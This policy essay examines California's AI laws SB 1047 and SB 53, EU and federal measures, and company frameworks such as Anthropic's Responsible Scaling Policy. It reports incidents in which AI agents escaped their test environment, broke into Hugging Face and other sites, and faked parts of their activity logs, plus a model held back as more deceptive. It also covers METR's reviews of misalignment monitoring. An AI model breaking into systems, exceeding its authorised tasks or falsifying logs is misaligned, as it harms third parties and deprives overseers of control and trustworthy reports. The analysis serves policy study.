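Even so, banks are much better protected than they were. According to Barr, large American banks' capital ratios have risen from roughly 5 percent around the time of the financial crisis to 12 percent or more today, partly because of the stress test. Stricter international rules also contributed. In 2020 American unemployment briefly passed 14 percent, well above the peak assumed in a typical stress test, yet no large bank failed and the tested banks' combined capital ratio rose from about 12 to 13 percent over the year. Much of the credit belongs to governments,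 which sent money to households and businesses that might otherwise have defaulted.

Years of routine testing also made an emergency response easier. The Federal Reserve had designed its 2020 scenario before the pandemic reached the United States. By June it had used its existing data and models to examine three much worse recessions, in which the banks' combined capital ratio fell as low as 7.7 percent. It then stopped large banks from buying back their shares and capped their dividends. Officials in 2020 already had the staff, data and legal means to act, whereas those in 2009 had to build a test during the crisis.

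## What happened when AI laws took the form of routine disclosure

California's frontier AI law had far less time to mature than the stress tests did, and was barely six months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, in 2024, and signed a milder one by Wiener a year later. The two bills are AI policy's closest thing to a comparison between an alarming safeguard and a routine one, although Wiener changed much more than the wording.

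### A veto and a milder bill

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage, and could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, an annual outside audit.

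*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face among the companies that publicly criticised the bill. Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his complaint that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", a criticism usually made of routine compliance.

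Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that both chambers had passed SB 1047. The bill's alarming purpose had therefore not put off a majority of legislators. It failed because the governor, whom the companies were lobbying, vetoed it, and a single veto can't show how much the tone mattered.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a better approach. The group's leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", in which companies disclose what they do about risk and others check it. Wiener rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around this idea. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as a transparency rule that would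 turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and give them a level playing field. The release made the bill seem routine mostly by putting these points first, since further down it also warned of catastrophic damage and quoted the experts on weapons and loss of control.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

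| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developer must test for critical harms before using or releasing a model | Developer must publish whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
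| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | For violations that cause serious harm or an imminent threat, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks |

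Wiener kept the duty to write and follow a safety plan, but he gave up nearly everything that could have stopped a release. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In its review of a proposed ballot measure to create an AI safety commission, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes the existing requirements as largely about public reporting.

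*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the technology industry had successfully lobbied to weaken the bill, and that Wiener had traded away safety and liability provisions. Three months later, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) added that late amendments had reduced the group of employees who qualified for whistleblower protection.

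With so much of the substance gone, SB 53's success is poor evidence that calm wording wins support. Newsom also had a personal reason to like the bill, since his own experts had supplied the idea. One commenter on Moses's overview wonders whether he signed it because he could now present it as his own. The politics had also shifted, because in July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a plan to block state AI laws.

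Milder laws based on disclosure spread to other states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with laws in New York and Illinois, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's bill was softened in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after winning changes that brought it closer to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The limits on release seem to have been a bigger obstacle than the talk of catastrophe, since the governors of California and New York resisted those limits but accepted disclosure laws that still define the danger by a number of deaths.

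### What the state learned from its own law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a violation, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a misreading but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A law that holds companies to their own frameworks is easier to comply with when those frameworks are vague. A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no penalties under SB 53.

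The break-in at Hugging Face was a much bigger test of the reporting rule. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to the state. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told an Assembly committee hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

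The threshold for reporting is high. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), reportable events include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, where the agents reached five customer datasets. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but not in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED took this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. That reading is open to dispute, since OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. However, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company's lawyers would have ample room to dispute that.

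SB 1047 had a better definition for this case, which would have covered a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the break-in would have qualified. It probably would have, although a company could dispute whether it met the condition about critical harm. The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This is a reasonable point, because an agency that receives a report of every minor intrusion may overlook the serious ones.

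Even a proper report would have told the public little. The state accepts reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the California Legislature exempted them from public records requests. From 2027, Cal OES must send legislators and the governor a yearly summary that omits companies' names and anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity.

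Large developers must also regularly send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. OpenAI's agents were running inside the company when they escaped, so the state may have had a summary directly relevant to the danger. Outsiders cannot tell whether the state had one, or whether it was any good. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

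What is known came through other channels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed further incidents themselves. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published an investigation of the July break-in, but only because OpenAI gave them access. They could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

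California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated OpenAI and filed a complaint against it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and the complaint accuses the company of responding mostly with blog posts, redacted messages and material that was already public.

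The title page of Bonta's complaint cites two older laws, on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not SB 53. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each unfair practice. That amount is far less than SB 53's maximum fine, but a court order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than either. Attorneys general elsewhere, including those of Iowa and Pennsylvania, also relied on general consumer protection and privacy statutes when they wrote jointly to OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

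The lawsuit is undecided, and OpenAI disputes its premise. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July.

The complaint uses both the routine and the catastrophic frame. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and treats the break-in as the foreseeable result of careless testing. A few pages later, it quotes current and former OpenAI employees on a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Bonta evidently saw no need to choose between the two frames. A judge can act on the familiar grounds of carelessness, and the employees' warnings explain why the matter is urgent.

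### The governor changes course

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It is hard to know how much the company gave up by doing so, because lawmakers were already angry and a firm that expects new rules has good reason to help write them.

In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that examine AI models for safety risks. A developer that hires one can mention the audit in court if someone sues over harm, but the audit does not settle whether the developer was at fault. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. Moses stresses that neither law requires developers to be audited.

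On 18 September the governor went further. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives its reasons in plain terms: apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It set deadlines in May and December 2027 for parts of the two auditor laws. It also told state agencies to report within two months on four possible changes to the law:

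- making large developers host verification organisations on site for regular audits
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include the kinds of loss of control that companies had recently reported

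Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, noted that Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier. Those rules, in SB 1047, included a kill switch and outside audits.

The recommendations made in response on 18 November went further than the order had suggested. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, not the companies, would set minimum safety standards, and independent experts would test models throughout training, development and use. Developers would report more kinds of incident and keep verified plans for shutting models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

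These recommendations bind nobody until the legislature passes a law. *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) collects praise for them and quotes no opponents. In it, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says he had not expected the ban on recursive self-improvement on page six. He also notes that the report leaves legislators to decide who selects and pays the verification organisations. That looks like one of the most important decisions in the scheme, given Gujarat's experience with auditors whom factories chose and paid.

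SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded laboratory with no products yet could avoid them. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI audits, liked a proposal to cover companies that invest heavily in AI research, regardless of their revenue.

The public case for the recommendations used both alarming and routine language. The governor's announcement warned of losing control over AI development. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, as saying there was "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches" at a frontier developer than of its models. His comparison presents AI as one more thing to inspect, but he used it to support a state power to shut models down, so routine language does not have to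 lead to modest requests.

Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, promised to start work on legislation in January 2027. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, Moses explains, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Legislators can make a law take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote. AVERI wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

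### Washington and Brussels

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licence requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures together amount to licensing in practice.

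Newsom overlooks that episode when he complains that Washington leaves regulation to the companies. No AI law prepared the way for the withdrawal, which happened a month before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. The government invoked an existing national-security power, much as Bonta later invoked nuisance law. This suggests that severe measures don't require years of preparation, but it doesn't do much to show that they can be made reliable. A company cannot easily plan for a voluntary framework that may suddenly become compulsory, and it has little idea what evidence would satisfy the officials.

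The federal government has also resisted state rules. In March, Newsom tightened the requirements for AI companies that sell to the state, and Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026) described a federal effort to pre-empt state oversight. Moses warns that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and expects any binding safety requirement to meet the same opposition. A state shutdown order would invite such opposition because it could interrupt services far beyond California.

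The European Union did things in the opposite order from California. Its AI Act of 2024 included fines and recalls from the outset, but delayed their enforcement against developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In the meantime, the Commission endorsed a code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can use to show they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to write a safety framework, report on each model and tell the AI Office about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

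The code's incident rule fits the events of July better than SB 53 does, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Benifei still complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from OpenAI's blog. OpenAI may not have missed the deadline, since it published the post within days of Hugging Face's announcement. The Commission could not have fined it at that point anyway, because its enforcement powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission sent out formal requests and talked publicly about recalls without having to go to a legislature first.

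That timing was lucky. Even a strong power that is due to start later is useful only if later governments keep the date, and other parts of the AI Act show how a date can slip. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It cited unfinished technical standards as a reason, and many European companies had been asking for a pause. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. If it had, the Commission would have had little more than a voluntary code for dealing with the summer's incidents.

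### Foundations or incidents

California is a weaker example than it first appears of policy sequencing, in which a modest law makes a stricter one easier. The governor signed a disclosure law, SB 53, and fourteen months later his advisers recommended standards, compulsory oversight and emergency shutdowns. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) calls SB 53 "a critical first step" whose purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Two of the report's many contributors have ties to the law. Cuéllar helped lead the group behind SB 53's approach, and another contributor now works at the state office that receives the incident reports. SB 53 also produced little public evidence in its first year, and legislators learned far more from Hugging Face, journalists and a subpoena.

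But even a disclosure law that doesn't produce good reports can make later legislation easier. By July 2026, California had a legal definition of a large frontier developer, an office responsible for incidents, and a department assigned to suggest updates to the law's scope. Twenty days after OpenAI's disclosure, a committee could ask a named official why the law had not applied. Legislators in a state without such a law would first have had to debate whether to have one. The break-in exposed a gap in an existing statute, and Newsom asked in his order how to close it. His spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

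But the spokesperson was using that argument to deflect criticism of the veto, and had begun by complaining that the question ignored SB 53. Critics of weak laws predict this sort of answer. It worked badly here because the incidents continued and Newsom soon ordered a review. With fewer incidents that summer, it might have worked for years.

The incidents also explain the timing better than SB 53 does. Newsom's order lists them as its reasons, and OpenAI changed its position after its own models caused the most serious one. The main ideas also predate SB 53. Compulsory audits and the ability to shut a model down were in SB 1047, and the two auditor bills dated from February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. SB 1047, although vetoed, seems to have contributed some of what sequencing theory would credit to the more modest SB 53. Its supporters had already drafted and debated the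 duties, and could bring them back when events made them popular. This makes MIRI's willingness to lose early votes look a little more sensible, although Wiener, unlike MIRI, took the compromise when he could get it.

The federal government offers a rough comparison with California. It had no frontier AI law before the incidents, yet demand for strict rules and outside audits grew in Washington too. The comparison can't show whether a mild law helps stronger measures pass, because neither California nor Congress has passed any yet.

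On this evidence, the incidents were probably the main cause of escalation, and SB 53 made it easier to turn alarm into specific amendments. This is a reason not to set the chance of escalation after a routine law very low in the earlier model of adoption and escalation. It only weakly supports a high estimate, because California had an unusual run of frightening incidents that killed nobody, and regulators cannot count on such clear warnings with so little harm.

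The mild law may also have delayed state AI policy. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced it by roughly two years. It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. An auditor might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing arrangements, or might have examined something else that year. A shutdown switch alone would have done little because, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days later. Of the changes now under discussion, continuous outside checks on how developers monitor their own models would address that failure most directly.

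Comparing SB 53 with the vetoed bill is unfair because Newsom would not sign that bill. Wiener's realistic choice in 2025 was between a disclosure law and no law. Legislators will face a different choice in 2027, when the companies' positions will also become clearer. OpenAI has asked for a stronger SB 53, but Moses expects AI laboratories to resist any law that would let a government switch off their models.

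## What routine safety procedures have done inside AI companies

The disclosure laws in California and New York mostly hold AI companies to safety frameworks that the companies write themselves, so the laws' effect depends largely on what the companies promise and how long they keep those promises. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is useful to track because the company has rewritten it several times and explained why. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic began reporting much more about the dangers of its models but gave up its clearest promise to stop.

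### A promise to pause

The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying the system required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. This attached a drastic measure to a fairly ordinary programme of tests.

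Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that rivals would copy the policy. It had also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments to act. It left the highest levels largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

The policy's clearest success is its effect on Anthropic's own staff. To meet the policy's third level, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, and it activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect the same month, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic is assessing itself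 when it credits the policy for the classifiers, but the explanation is plausible because engineers had a definite requirement to meet before a launch.

### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. It lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately lists more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

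| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training | No promise to pause alone |
| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements tied to each safety level | Public goals that Anthropic may miss, with published grades |
| Reports on overall risk | Occasional, including a pilot in 2025 | Every three to six months |
| Outside review of those reports | A trial with the pilot | Required in some circumstances |

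Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests had not produced clear answers. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

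The second reason was that governments had acted slowly and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Unclear tests are the biggest problem for routine safeguards in general. An if-then commitment works only if people can tell when the "if" has happened, and a company under pressure to launch has good reason to say that it hasn't. But Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty in 2025 and switched on the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Those safeguards were a reasonable burden, while a pause would be a far greater one, especially if rivals kept going. The size of the burden therefore probably mattered as much as the quality of the tests.

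Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That would have been a clear case of decoupling, and outsiders might not have noticed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for its openness. He complains that it has replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, but he would rather it broke the commitments openly than silently just before a release.

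Anthropic could always revise the policy, so the pledge was never binding the way a law is. The company withdrew it before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been most expensive. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone counting on a voluntary routine to produce a drastic measure later.

The revisions have continued. Anthropic updated its policy page on 26 May, and the contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) list new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, because models change and a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But revision also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model is safer than the last one or has only met a different standard.

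### A separate document for the law

Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and the company's response to incidents. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that under the law, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment two months later, but announced the change publicly.

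The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised both decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his complaint that the compliance framework is weaker than the scaling policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. That gap matters because OpenAI's agents were running inside OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility in both documents.

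OpenAI also has two documents, a *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's law and the EU's code of practice, and an older *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to severe risks. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older document may go beyond the law and use different definitions of catastrophic risk.

Companies have a defensible reason to keep the legal document separate from the voluntary framework. A company that could be fined for breaking any promise in its framework will promise less, so a separate legal document lets it set more ambitious aims elsewhere. But the law then mainly protects the less ambitious promises. Supporters of SB 53 tend to overlook this drawback of turning voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

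Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, according to Anthropic. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind uses its safety case to decide how safe is safe enough. Their objection applies to some extent to all three developers, because each can change its own standard.

### Tests that stopped a release

Voluntary procedures can still stop a product release. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying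 within the tasks people had authorised (cited in Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

The company tested a model before release, disliked the result and held back a product it could have sold, apparently without an order from any regulator. Supporters of routine safeguards hope for this kind of outcome, and it is evidence that such tests are not only for show.

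The timing makes it harder to know how much the tests influenced OpenAI's decision. The company was already in trouble over the break-in at Hugging Face, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A year earlier, OpenAI might have responded to the same test result by making a quick fix and launching the model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

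An earlier pause at OpenAI had mixed causes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The rules for the top level, "Critical", apply during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal evaluations, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

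Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to pause and a term for the danger, but nobody outside the company can tell whether a worrying test score would have led to a pause without the embarrassment. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

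Delaying a release also does little about a model that is dangerous inside the company. OpenAI seems to have recognised this. On the day it delayed GPT-6.1, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so for now they are more a goal than a commitment. Still, the summer's alarm had led the company to propose more documentation during training, when it might do more good.

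### Low risk on weak evidence

Anthropic's risk reports began as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the pilot and has reviewed several Anthropic reports since. In its later reviews, METR has generally agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it.

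In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR reached this conclusion partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that the risk from models automating research was very low, but called the evidence in the company's report "inadequate to establish this".

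The October review is the most critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their makers did not intend, was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

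Someone who hears only that an outside reviewer agreed with Anthropic will probably assume that the safeguards work. METR's reasoning gives little support for that assumption, and its main reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Treating a period without incidents as evidence of safety is also risky. It is reasonable for a model that millions of people have already used, but engineers reasoned in much the same way about the space shuttle's seals before the *Challenger* disaster.

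The reports have nevertheless made Anthropic reveal a good deal. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing more in August than it had to. The disclosures included a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Regular reports also let readers see that the overall verdict on misalignment changed from "very low" in the 2025 pilot to "low" in August 2026. However, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could request an external review and had not done so.

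The public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the private one in at least one place. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

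In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A warning threshold is useful only if people act when a model gets close to it, so "less than two" left out the most important information. The public cannot properly check the judgment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is fair for this subject, but it leaves readers having to trust METR.

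### How independent the reviewers are

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

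Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer accept such embedded evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

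METR's published criticism suggests that these ties have not made it simply agreeable. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can embarrass Anthropic but cannot force it to act. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisors, yet Credit Suisse collapsed even after its supervisors had listed hundreds of problems.

### Whether procedure dulled urgency

Many staff at frontier developers are plainly worried about catastrophe even though they have worked under safety frameworks for years, which is evidence that routine procedures don't make people stop worrying. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

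Amodei also called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

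Amodei's company, Anthropic, runs one of the most elaborate sets of safety procedures in the industry, and he wants the state to have powers that go well beyond them. This is good evidence against the strong claim that safety procedures stop people from treating risks as urgent. Some of his proposals extend procedures that Anthropic already follows, which suggests that a routine can serve as a model for stricter rules.

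The letter doesn't settle the matter, though, because its signatories chose to sign and may not represent their colleagues, some of whom may have stopped worrying. Many people also join these companies because they already fear what AI might do, so they may have stayed worried despite the procedures. The letter also appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, likewise links Altman's interest in a joint pause to resignations, researchers' warnings and news of agents escaping their test environments. These incidents might have overcome a complacency that would return in a year with fewer of them.

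David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of shaping regulation to suit itself (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). Anthropic already pays for risk reports and hosts evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a new competitor. Supporters of policy sequencing count on companies having this motive. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and the power to block training would also apply to Anthropic.

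The charge is stronger against a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that it would also have made blocking a dangerous system very hard for the federal government. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

Calvin's complaints also include the best evidence for a weaker claim, that familiar procedures can make a particular warning look ordinary. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that the model had misaligned goals. Engineers fix misconfigurations routinely, so this explanation can make the incidents look ordinary. Anthropic later walked the letter back.
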